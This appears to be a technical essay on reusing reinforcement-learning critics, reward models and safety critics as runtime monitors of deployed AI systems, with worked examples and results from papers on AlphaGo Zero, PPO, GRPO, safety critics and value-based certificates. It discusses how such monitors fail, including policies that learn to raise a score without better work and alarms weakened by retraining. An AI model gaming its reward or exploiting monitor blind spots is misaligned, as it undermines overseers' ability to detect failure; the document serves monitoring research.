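# Using value functions and reward-model scores to monitor deployed AI systems

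## Value functions, reward models and what a monitor needs from them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward. Developers often train a second network to help. It may be a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, or a reward model, which rates what the system has produced. Both kinds of network can still run after training, so they could keep scoring a deployed system's prospects or its output. Operators could treat a low score as a warning that the system is about to fail, is in danger, or faces a task beyond its competence.

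AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, used a training-time estimate in this way. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single network with two outputs for each board position: a probability for every possible move, and a value between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. Before each move, the program searched 1,600 simulated continuations and averaged the network's values over the positions it reached. To save computing time, it resigned a game as clearly lost when the values of both the current position and the best next position were below a threshold.

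A game that ends in resignation doesn't show whether the player who resigned could have won. To measure how often resigning was a mistake, Silver and colleagues turned resignation off in 10% of the self-play games and played them to the end. A false positive was a game in which a player fell below the resignation threshold but went on to win. The training pipeline automatically adjusted the threshold to keep the share of false positives below 5%.

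Later chess systems also used resignation thresholds. The training runs in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) played 20% of games to the end and resigned the others if the expected score fell to 5% or less. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) replaced the fixed threshold with one based on continuous measurement. Its pipeline disables resignation in a fifth of games and uses them to count, for each candidate threshold, how often a resignation would have thrown away a draw or a win. A threshold qualifies only after at least 100 such cases, and only if a one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is 2.5% or less. These checks matter because a wrong resignation adds a false result to the network's next training data. Even with them, the error estimates sometimes rose above the target.

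Board games suit a rule like this because the reward is exactly what the developers care about, and the training positions all come from the program's own play. Data are also plentiful. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million games, so about 490,000 of them should have been played to the end with resignation turned off.

### Returns, values and critics

A policy is the system that chooses the actions. The state is what it has to go on at a given moment: a board position, a camera image, or for a language model the prompt plus the text so far. Each action (a move, a motor command, the next token of text) may bring a reward, and the return is the sum of rewards from that point to the end of the episode:

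Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make distant rewards count for less. Language-model training usually sets it to 1. The value function V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. A critic is a network that learns to estimate V or Q while the policy trains.

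Much of the appeal of value functions for monitoring is that they can give a probability of success. If the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, given at the end without discounting, then V(s) is the probability that the policy will succeed from state s. AlphaGo Zero uses a scale from −1 to 1 instead, so a value of −0.9 corresponds to a 5% chance of winning. With other rewards, the value is an expected total, which does not measure risk.

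Developers train critics for a different purpose. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual method in early work on training language models from human feedback, is an actor-critic method, meaning that a policy and a critic learn together. One round goes roughly like this:

1. The current policy attempts a batch of tasks, and each attempt earns a reward.
2. The critic predicts, at every step of every attempt, the return still to come.
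3. The algorithm subtracts the prediction from the return that followed. The result is an estimate of the advantage, positive where things went better than the critic predicted.
4. An update makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push an action's probability far from its old value in one go.
5. A separate update moves the critic's predictions towards the observed returns, by minimising the squared error.

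The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with an answer that receives a reward of 0.73. The critic's prediction rises from 0.45 at an early token to 0.73 at the last, so the early token has an advantage of 0.28 and the last has an advantage of zero. Only these differences matter for training, but a monitor can use the predictions themselves as a running forecast of the answer's score.

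The critic serves here as a baseline. Subtracting its prediction, which depends only on the state, from the return makes the policy update less noisy without changing its expected direction. PPO implementations usually also replace part of the observed return with the critic's later predictions, to a degree set by a parameter λ. At λ = 1 they use observed returns alone. Smaller values of λ reduce the noise further, but the critic's errors then bias the update. With λ at or near 1, a policy can train well with a mediocre critic, so a successful training run is weak evidence that a critic reused from it is accurate.

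### Pipelines with no critic to reuse

Many language-model pipelines have no critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is used as the advantage for every token in that answer. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, omitting the critic reduces a run's memory use by close to half. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source community has largely abandoned critics since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. The group average can't replace a critic at runtime, because computing it requires several finished and graded answers to the same prompt.

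Critics may be coming back into use, though. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO over more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts. GRPO caught up as the batches grew, and sometimes did better, but it needed larger batches on longer and more complex tasks. When they trained a model to work in a computer terminal, GRPO matched PPO only at 2,048 attempts per update, the largest batch they tried (with a single training run per setting). Attempts take the most compute on long agent tasks, so a critic looks most worth having there, and those are arguably also the tasks where a monitor would be most useful.

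In the same experiments, the critics received privileged information that the policy did not, including the reference answer and a worked solution for the mathematics problems. This is a sensible way to get a better baseline, but a critic that needs the reference answer cannot score a live question, because no reference answer is available in deployment. A team that hopes to reuse its critic as a monitor has to plan for this before training starts.

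### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and a finished response and returns a single number. In the standard recipe, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to give the preferred one the higher score. The training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 2.3 means little by itself. The policy then trains on these scores, which replace the reward that a game or simulator would supply.

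Two related kinds of model are more common in mathematics and coding. An outcome reward model estimates, at each token, the probability that the final answer will be correct. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of process reward model that are easy to confuse. The first predicts whether a step is correct in itself, and the second predicts how likely the step is to lead to a correct answer. A correct step in a hopeless approach should score well with the first kind and badly with the second, which is close to a value function.

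| Score | What it estimates | Source of its training targets | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic (value function) | Return still to come | The policy's own recent attempts | Baseline during training |
| Preference reward model | Quality of a whole response, relative to others | Comparisons between responses | Reward for training; choosing among answers |
| Outcome reward model | Chance that the final answer is correct | Fixed right-or-wrong labels | Checking and reranking answers |
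| Process reward model | Soundness or promise of each step | Labels on individual steps | Guiding search; scoring worked solutions |

Liu and colleagues group the uses of reward models in reasoning by stage. Reward models supply rewards during reinforcement learning, filter machine-written training data, and, at inference, pick the best of several candidate answers or steer a search. Process reward models tend to do better than outcome reward models at inference when reliable step scores are available. Their advantage during reinforcement learning is less clear, partly because policies learn to exploit their noisier scores.

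Picking the best of several candidates tolerates more scoring error than monitoring does. A reward model that scores every answer to a hard question too high can still rank the right one first. A monitor usually has only one run to score and must determine whether that run is good enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists one option for outcome reward models that is already a simple monitor. It flags a response if the predicted probability of correctness falls below a threshold at any token.

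### Alarms, errors and delay

A monitor is a rule for when to raise an alarm, based on a score available while the system runs. Its false alarm rate is the share of good runs it flags, and its detection rate is the share of bad runs it flags. People often want to know instead what share of the alarms are wrong, which depends on how common failure is.

If 100 of 1,000 runs fail, a monitor that detects 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs will flag 80 failures and 45 good runs, so 36% of its alarms are wrong. If only 10 runs fail, the same monitor flags 8 failures and about 50 good runs, and 86% of its alarms are wrong. In Go, where one of the two players loses every game, about 6% of its alarms would be wrong.

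Silver and colleagues do not say whether AlphaGo Zero's 5% false-positive figure is a share of winnable games or of resignations, whereas Braun measures wrong resignations as a share of all resignations. The choice makes little difference in a two-player game, but a very large one for a deployed system that fails once in a hundred runs.

Detection delay is the time between a run going wrong and the alarm. Designers can accept a longer delay in exchange for fewer false alarms. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper on the Go program KataGo, describes test matches between network versions in which a side resigns only if both sides' estimates have put its chance of winning below 5% on each of the last five turns. This rule prevents a single outlying estimate from ending a game, but it also delays the alarm until at least the fifth bad turn. That delay is harmless in Go, but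 a robot arm that is about to knock something over may need to be stopped in fewer than five steps.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are different measures of how good a score is. A score is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the runs with a predicted 70% chance of success do succeed. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average prediction and the actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by the number of runs. Discrimination is how well the score ranks good runs above bad ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen good run scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.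 The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.

Suppose ten runs, five of which succeed, and two candidate scores:

| | Prediction for the 5 successes | Prediction for the 5 failures | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
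| Score B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Score A ranks the runs perfectly but is badly calibrated, since it gives an 85% chance of success to runs that all fail. Score B is perfectly calibrated and has the better Brier score, but it carries no information about any particular run. Score A is the better basis for a monitor, because a threshold of 0.9 separates the successful runs from the failed ones without error. Finding that threshold takes labelled runs, though. An operator who took the scores at face value and set the threshold at 0.5 would never get an alarm, and could not discover the mistake without labelled runs.

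Something similar happens in practice. Braun tested how well a search-based value predicted the results of chess games that had hit a length limit. At an earlier and a later stage of training, the value picked the right winner in over 98% of the games that had one. The Brier score nevertheless improved from 0.444 to 0.193. (Draws count towards the Brier score and not towards the 98%, so calibration may not account for the whole gap.)

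### The case for reuse

Runtime warnings are needed. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control*, Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025) divide the safety of robots built on large pretrained models into the periods before deployment, between deployment and an incident, and after an incident. They find much room for further study in the middle period, when a monitor would work.

Critics and reward models are attractive for monitoring because they come with the policy, whereas a purpose-built failure detector normally needs its own data and training. They can also need little extra compute to run. AlphaGo Zero's value output, for example, is a few extra layers on a network that has to run anyway. In PPO for language models, the critic is typically another copy of the model, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it as computationally demanding to train. That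 training is finished by deployment, but running a second large network beside the first still takes extra compute. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about reward models, especially those that write a critique before giving a score.

The best argument, to my mind's-eye reader's likely surprise, concerns neither cost nor convenience.

Unlike a generic detector, a critic is trained on the policy's own attempts, including its characteristic mistakes, and its training targets change as the policy changes. Reward models have less of this advantage because developers usually fix their labels before the policy starts to change.

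Whether a particular score deserves the job depends on three questions.

The score may not measure what the operator cares about. A critic predicts reward, and a reward model imitates judgements of quality. The operator may want to know whether the system might cause damage or is in a situation it can't handle, and the reward may not account for either.

A monitor needs scores that are accurate for the single run an operator has to decide on. A value function can be a useful baseline on average and still be wrong about that run, and so can a reward model that picks good answers out of a group.

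A score that was accurate in training may not stay accurate in deployment, because deployment brings new inputs and a policy trained against the score may have learned to raise it without doing better work. Accuracy can fall even on unseen data of a familiar kind. Silver and colleagues report that an earlier AlphaGo network predicted the results of amateur games with an error of 0.19 on games from its training set and 0.37 on games outside it. For a newer network that learned moves and results together, the errors were 0.177 and 0.185. Liu and colleagues find that many reward models, particularly those that return only a number, still perform poorly when the subject, the difficulty or the format of the reasoning changes.

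## What a value estimate says about danger and competence

Even a perfectly trained critic predicts only an average. Take one state s, and let G be the return that follows it, which varies from run to run. The critic outputs a single number f for that state, and training moves f to reduce the expected squared error. That error has two parts:

E[(G − f)² | s] = (f − E[G | s])² + Var(G | s)

The variance of the return doesn't depend on f, so the best f makes the first part zero. This happens at f = E[G | s], the conditional mean of the return, which is V(s) by definition. A real critic reaches V(s) only with unlimited data from the current policy and a network that can fit any function. Critics that train on their own later predictions also estimate V(s), using the Bellman equation, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], where s′ is the next state.

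When the only reward is an undiscounted 0 or 1 at the end, the value is the probability of success. The squared error is then the Brier score, so training directly optimises the quality of the forecast. Even a perfect critic has an expected squared error of p(1 − p) in a state with success probability p, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5. A high critic loss can therefore come from a bad critic or an unpredictable task.

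The critic also averages over whatever its input leaves out. Suppose two equally common situations produce the same camera image, and the policy succeeds in 90% of runs from one and 10% from the other. The ideal output is 0.5 for both, which is perfectly calibrated but can't be used to tell which situation the system is in.

### When the value is not a probability

Discounting makes a state's value depend on both the chance of success and the time it takes. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for success, a state that is certain to lead to success in 100 steps has a value of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A state on the last step with a 40% chance of success has a value of 0.40. A monitor that flags values below 0.38 would flag the first state but miss the second, which has a 60% chance of failure.

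Shaped rewards create a different problem by letting the same value correspond to different chances of success. Developers often add small rewards for progress, such as moving a gripper closer to an object, because a policy learns slowly from a single reward at the end. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and progress earns up to 0.5. A value of 0.5 could mean that the run will collect all the progress reward and certainly fail, or that it has a one-in-three chance of collecting both rewards in full and will otherwise collect nothing. An operator can undo the shaping if each step's extra reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor and Φ(s) is a known measure of progress that is zero at the end of the episode. The discounted sum of these extra rewards from state s is exactly −Φ(s), so adding Φ(s) to the value removes their effect. Few reward functions can be corrected this easily,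 and some include terms unrelated to the task. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm in robotics, rewards randomness in the policy's actions, and its critic's predictions include that bonus.

Harms that the reward omits are worse, because no correction can recover them. A robot that earns reward only for delivering a cup gets the same return whether or not it breaks a vase on the way, so more data would not help. A harm lowers the value only by the amount of reward it is expected to remove. If a walking robot earns reward at every step and a fall ends the episode, the value drops when a fall becomes likely. Just before the episode is due to end, little reward is left to lose, so the same fall hardly changes the value.

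### Equal values, unequal danger

Even when the reward penalises harm, a state's value can fail to show the risk of it, because value is an average over possible returns. From state A, the policy always gets a return of 8. From state B, it gets 10 with probability 0.9 and crashes with probability 0.1, for a return of −10. The value of B is therefore 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, the same as A's. A third state, C, always returns 3 and never leads to a crash, so its value is lower than B's even though it is safer.

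| State | Value | Standard deviation of return | Mean of worst 10% of returns | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 6 | −10 | 10% |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

An alarm that goes off when the value is below 5 would flag C, which is harmless, and miss B. No other threshold separates B from A.

A distributional critic would distinguish A from B because it predicts the spread of possible returns, for example as a set of quantiles or as a probability for each of many bins. A monitor could use the mean of the worst 10% of returns, known as conditional value at risk, which is 8 for A and −10 for B.

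This helps only if the bad outcomes have distinctive returns and the training data contain enough of them. If the penalty for running out of time is also 10 points, a timeout and a crash look the same in the distribution. And if a state leads to a crash once in a thousand visits, there is about a 37% chance that a thousand visits will include no crash. A narrow predicted spread may therefore mean only that the critic's training data didn't include the bad outcome.

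### A value belongs to one policy

Fine-tuning a policy, removing one of its tools or shortening its time limit changes the true value of a state, even if the state looks the same. The critic will still give the same output for that state until someone retrains it.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) describes how data from the random, unsafe policy at the start of training can distort a critic that predicts failures. A cautious action can look dangerous because reckless actions follow it in the data. The estimate may be right for that early policy but far too pessimistic for the finished one.

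A monitor that intervenes also changes the policy. Suppose a state leads to failure in 50% of runs if nobody steps in, and in 5% if an alarm brings in a human operator. A critic trained on runs without interventions should estimate a 50% chance of failure, while one trained on runs with them should estimate 5%. The alarm should use the 50% estimate, since the other is low only because the alarm works. Data collected after deployment will include the interventions, so routine retraining could gradually lower the critic's estimates until the alarm stops going off.

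### Hard tasks and mistakes

A low value can mean that the task was hard from the start or that the policy has just made a mistake. The history of the value helps to tell these apart. A run that begins at 0.2 and stays there was unpromising all along, while a run that drops from 0.9 to 0.2 has gone wrong somewhere. With a single final reward and no discounting, each change in value splits exactly into two parts:

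V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) = [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + [V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

The first bracket is the advantage, the effect of the chosen action, and the second is luck, the effect of the environment's response. Suppose a coding agent has a 0.9 chance of success. It deletes a file it needs, which lowers the chance to 0.3, and then finds that the backup is out of date, which lowers it to 0.2. The mistake lowered the chance by 0.6 and the bad luck lowered it by 0.1, but a critic that estimates only V shows just the total drop of 0.7. For a language model writing without tools, the second bracket is always zero, because the text so far and the chosen token determine the next state.

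Both brackets average zero under the policy, so an accurate value shouldn't drift predictably in either direction. If it sinks in most runs, including the successful ones, the early estimates were too high. (How accurate the critics of real language models are is an empirical matter.)

However, the advantage compares an action with the policy's own average, so a mistake that the policy always makes has an advantage of zero. If a policy takes the wrong turning every time, the value is already low before the turning and doesn't fall afterwards. A better policy might succeed in 90% of runs from the same state, but this policy's value function wouldn't show that. A low value is therefore good evidence that this policy will probably fail, but poor evidence about whether the task is hard or the policy is incompetent. The difference matters when an operator has to decide whether to hand the task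 to a stronger system or give it up.

### Safety critics

The most direct way to measure danger is to train a critic on danger. Srinivasan and colleagues label each state as a failure (the robot has fallen, say) or not, and train a safety critic on this target:

Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure state, and otherwise γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Without discounting, this is the probability that the policy will fail at some point after taking action a. It would be 0 for state A and 0.1 for state B. With discounting, it again combines the probability of failure with the time until failure, so the discount factor limits how early an alarm can trigger. At γ = 0.9, a certain failure 20 steps away scores only 0.12, and an alarm with a threshold of 0.2 would not trigger until the failure was 15 steps away.

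Srinivasan and colleagues train the safety critic where failures are tolerable, then use it to block actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold while the policy learns a new task. If every candidate action exceeds the threshold, the system takes the least risky one. In a simulated navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of runs. A simulated four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as with plain SAC. On a third task, turning a cube with a robot hand, the method dropped the cube least often, but plain SAC performed the task better. The threshold's effect was easy to interpret, as the navigating agent walked around the pits at 0.05 and took the bridge at 0.2.

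Worst cases policy gradients, one of the methods compared, learns a distribution over returns and trains the policy to improve the lowest ones. It led to more safety violations than the safety critic. This is some evidence in favour of predicting failure directly, although the experiment compared training methods, not alarms.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that their method keeps the discounted risk below the threshold, under four assumptions. The safety critic must be exact. The earlier training data must cover every state and action encountered later. Every safe state must offer some safe action, and any action that can lead directly to failure must do so with a probability above some minimum. An operator cannot assume that the first two hold in deployment, and the experiments did not rely on any of the four.

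*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same training target but comes closer to a runtime monitor. When the safety critic's predicted risk for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over and tries to reduce the risk. The critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded examples of violations, such as driving an agent towards the nearest obstacle. In a task of pulling one block out from among others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. Without this early training, performance was much worse.

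Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred but failed to prevent it, so they suggest that the signal that activates the policy could also call a human supervisor. An alarm that was nearly always on would also be active before most violations, so the false alarm rate matters as much.

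False alarms are a particular risk with conservative safety critics, which deliberately bias their cost estimates upward to avoid missing a danger. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou et al., 2026) aims to limit this bias to where it is needed. Its Uncertain Safety Critic predicts total discounted future cost, not a probability. It applies more conservatism to samples that would change the critic's parameters a lot, a sign of uncertainty, and doubles the weight where the predicted cost is above average. It then corrects the most uncertain estimates using nearby ones that are more certain.

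In a simulated driving task, this reduced the error in the slope of the predicted cost from 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic to 0.10. The conservative critic's error was 1.95. An accurate slope helps in training because it gives the policy a direction to move in. A threshold alarm depends more on the contrast between safe and unsafe states, and the conservative critic had the smallest error in that contrast, at 0.04, against 0.08 for the new critic and 0.09 for the ordinary one. The headline reduction in violations, a cut of nearly 40% in average cost in a button-pressing task (from 9.50 to 6.01), is relative to a policy with no safety critic. The ordinary and conservative critics cut the cost further, to 5.96 and 5.57, but earned less reward. None of these experiments tested a runtime alarm.

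Safety critics also have little to learn from when failures are rare. Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a cost of 1 in unsafe states and 0 everywhere else carries no information about neighbouring states. They instead estimate the proportion of a region of states in which the policy would act unsafely, and penalise the policy for it during training.

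### Scoring the weakest moment of a run

Some policies have no reward at all. An imitation-learning policy copies human demonstrations, so its training leaves no critic behind. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, build one afterwards for robot arms that grasp objects. They score each moment on whether the object is in view, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small network weights the three scores according to the stage of the task and subtracts a threshold. The result, h(s, a), is positive when the situation looks acceptable. The critic's target is the lowest such score still to come:

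Q(s, a) = min(h(s, a), γQ(s′, π(s′)))

Here π(s′) is the policy's next action, and the recursion ends at +1 for a success or −1 for a failure. An ordinary value function sums rewards, so many good moments can offset a disastrous one. Taking a minimum prevents this. Discounting is also less of a problem here, because it shrinks a negative target towards zero but cannot make it positive. A threshold at zero can therefore, in principle, catch a failure however far ahead it is.

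Ahmed and Begum built a visual simulator from 100 photographs so that they could collect failures without breaking a robot. They ran the policy in it about 500 times per task with the objects moved or turned, and about 40% of the runs failed. In use, a negative Q triggers small corrections to the action until Q is positive again. On two tabletop tasks, with 50 real runs per condition, success rose from 20–25% to 100%. The critic's AUROC was 99.3%. It classed 0.84% of unsafe states as safe and 1.58% of safe states as unsafe.

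These are the best detection figures of any method here, but they hold only within narrow limits. The objects moved by at most 5 cm and turned by at most 30 degrees in both training and testing, and the predictions become unreliable beyond that. Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. A 25% success rate is impossible in exactly 50 runs, and the paper gives the warning time before failure as both 410 and 23 milliseconds, the latter being shorter than one control step.

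It is also unclear how much of the detection comes from predicting later outcomes. In a comparison on 480 episodes, the momentary score h and the critic both had an AUROC of 0.999 on single steps. Among states that looked fine at the time, the critic was about three times as good as h at separating those from runs that later failed from the rest. Disagreement among five copies of the policy was almost useless as a signal, with an AUROC of 0.525, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action.

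The expected calibration error was 0.37, which Ahmed and Begum call reasonable. That would be very poor if Q were a probability, but Q is a safety margin, and the alarm uses only its sign.

### How much a mistake would cost

An operator with limited attention may want to know when a mistake would have serious consequences, whether or not one is likely. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defines the criticality of a moment as the expected loss of discounted reward if the policy takes n random actions and then resumes its normal behavior. In the video game Pong, criticality is low while the ball is far away and high just before the ball reaches the paddle.

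Measuring criticality directly means replaying the game many times from the same point, which is too slow for live use, so Grushin and colleagues use proxies that are faster to compute. The proxy is the gap between the largest and smallest log-probability for a policy that outputs action probabilities, or between the largest and smallest Q-value for one that outputs Q-values. They record both the proxy and the measured criticality at 1,000 moments, and use these data to convert a proxy value into a safety margin. The margin is the number of random actions the system can take before the expected loss exceeds a chosen tolerance, with 95% confidence. On held-out moments from two games and two training algorithms, the 95% bounds held between 93% and 100% of the time.

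The proxy gave mixed results as an alarm. In the shooting game Beamrider, Grushin and colleagues found that the reading just before the agent's death was among the highest 5% of all readings in 47% of deaths for an agent trained with A3C, an algorithm that uses action probabilities. The figure was only 22% for an agent trained with APE-X, which uses Q-values. Chance would give 5%. The warning could also come very late. With a tolerance of 1 point of reward, the APE-X agent's average margin four steps before death was 4.50 actions, hardly below its overall average of 4.72, and it fell to 2.00 only at the last step. The warning came earlier for the A3C agent, whose average margin was 3.42 at four steps, compared with 9.20 overall.

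Criticality measures what is at stake, which is different from danger. A competent policy crossing a narrow bridge is in a highly critical state but may be quite safe. A policy that is certain to crash whatever it does has a criticality of zero, because random actions can't make things worse. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that criticality can also be low when the policy itself is about to make the fatal mistake, because replacing its action with a random one would do little harm and might even help. They expect the proxy for criticality to be high anyway if the policy usually acts well in similar situations, so the alarm works partly because the proxy differs from actual criticality.

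A good policy doesn't guarantee a good proxy either. Their Pong agent averaged between 20 and 21 points out of 21, yet its proxy seemed to underrate some important moments.

### When a value function can prove something

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under strict conditions, a value function can prove that a policy will meet a specification with probability 1. The simplest case is a policy that must keep returning to a target region. The proof uses a function W that is never negative and falls on average by at least some fixed amount ε at every step outside the target. W cannot fall forever, so the system must reach the target. Outside the target, W is a supermartingale, meaning a quantity that doesn't rise on average.

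W can be built from a value function whose reward is 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. Outside the target, the Bellman equation becomes V(s) = γE[V(s′)], so the value rises on average by (1 − γ)E[V(s′)] at each step. The largest possible value is C = 1/(1 − γ), so W = C − V is never negative and falls as the system approaches the target. Discounting means the value cannot be read as a probability, but it is essential here because an undiscounted probability of reaching the target would be 1 in every state and would not measure progress.

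The result needs several conditions:

- The system must start in a known set of states and never leave it.
- From every state in that set, the policy must reach the target with probability 1.
- The expected time to get there must have a fixed upper limit.
- The reward must be the specific one that matches the property.

An ordinary critic fails the last condition because it is trained on a task reward. More complicated specifications, such as reaching one region while avoiding another, need a more elaborate reward. One version requires computing the sets of states that the policy can never leave, which Abate and colleagues call generally unrealistic. The other discounts only the steps that carry a reward or a penalty.

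An experiment tested the theory on a 20 × 20 grid with slippery movement and eight specifications. Each specification had one policy that always satisfied it and one that did not. The certificates were valid for all eight good policies and failed for all eight bad ones, and separate model-checking software confirmed the results. But the grid was small enough to calculate the value functions exactly.

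A learned critic has no such guarantee. Training reduces the average squared error, but the certificate has to hold at every state in the set, including states that are rare in the training data. The margins can also be small. For example, with γ = 0.99 and a target 100 steps away in which the system then stays, values run from 0 to 100, and W falls by only about 0.37 on the first step. If the critic is 0.2 too high at one state and 0.2 too low at the next, the estimated W no longer falls. Each of those errors is only 0.2% of the scale and would hardly affect an alarm.

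In principle, checking the conditions directly on a learned W avoids this problem, because if they hold, the proof is valid wherever W came from. But the check needs the true probabilities of each next state and must cover every state in the set, which is difficult for a robot with camera input. Certainty is also a demanding requirement, and *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) relaxes it by proving a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target. If the check fails, the policy may be unsafe, or the critic may simply be inaccurate. Abate and colleagues leave open how to diagnose and correct such errors in a learned value function.

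## How well language-model critics predict success

A language model's critic is unusually easy to check because researchers can restart the policy from exactly the same partial answer many times, whereas they can't return a real robot to exactly the same position hundreds of times. They let the policy finish the answer each time, and the fraction of final answers that are correct is an unbiased estimate of the partial answer's true value.

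*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test PPO's critics. The work dates from 2024 and its larger model has only 7 billion parameters, but tests from 2026 had similar results. The policies received a reward of 1 for solving a mathematics problem and 0 for failing, without discounting, so the true value was the probability of a correct answer. At each reasoning step, the researchers averaged the rewards from 256 sampled continuations and compared the average with the critic's prediction.

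A prediction counted as accurate if it came within 0.05 of the sampled average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of the 7B model's critic started low and gradually rose to about 65%. The critic often gave high values to states from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low values to promising ones.

The margin of 0.05 is strict. When the true value is 0.5, an average of 256 continuations has a standard error of about 0.03, so even a perfect critic would fall within it only about 89% of the time. For comparison, VinePPO's method replaces the critic with the average of a few fresh continuations at each step (nine by default), and its accuracy was between 70% and 90% throughout training.

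Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one its highest value. For most of training, it did so about 20% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, and it improved only slightly later. Using the small samples of continuations identified the best step far more reliably, so the steps did differ enough to rank.

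The critic's error also grew as the solution went on, while the sampled estimates became more accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had partly memorised how solutions begin, because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied. A monitor's error should instead shrink as a run nears its end, since the outcome should become easier to predict.

A standard check on the critic showed none of these problems. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in true values v the predictions v̂ account for, where v̄ is the average true value:

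explained variance = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

The explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks, which Kazemnejad and colleagues took as a sign of a well-trained critic. A critic can score this well without distinguishing between steps if most of the variation is between problems. For example, the average success rate might vary across problems with a standard deviation of 0.35, while the value at individual steps varies around the problem's average with a standard deviation of 0.15. A critic that outputs each problem's exact average at every step would then have an explained variance of 0.84, but it couldn't rank two steps of the same solution.

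### Little more than the difficulty of the question

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, found almost exactly this pattern. Their State Value Estimation Benchmark (SVEB) pairs partial answers with reference values, each averaged over 20 sampled continuations. In the first experiment, they froze a 1.5B policy, trained a critic on its recorded attempts, and tested the critic on about 5,000 partial answers to roughly 1,000 mathematics problems. The baseline was the average reward of 40 attempts at the same problem, which is the figure GRPO uses and is the same at every step.

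The baseline's mean absolute error was 0.164. With λ = 1, the critic's was 0.161 on held-out data and 0.152 on its training data. With λ = 0.95, the critic did slightly worse. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the baseline from the critic's predictions, the differences clustered tightly around zero. The critic had in effect learned to predict how hard the problem was, and its predictions changed little with what the policy then wrote.

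They repeated the test in five subject areas with a 3B policy, this time using only critics that had already trained on the test data. The table gives the mean absolute error of each estimate.

| Estimate | Number-heavy maths | General maths | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 40 attempts at the problem | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| Critic | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
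| One sampled continuation | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Two sampled continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Three sampled continuations | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

In every area, the critic predicted success better than one sampled continuation and worse than two. But sampling isn't a good substitute for the critic at runtime, because the continuations need grades, which only some tasks provide automatically (code with tests, for example). If the policy uses tools, the extra continuations might also send emails or delete files. Chen and colleagues' own methods beat the critic in most areas by comparing a partial answer with other attempts at the same problem, but those attempts need grades too.

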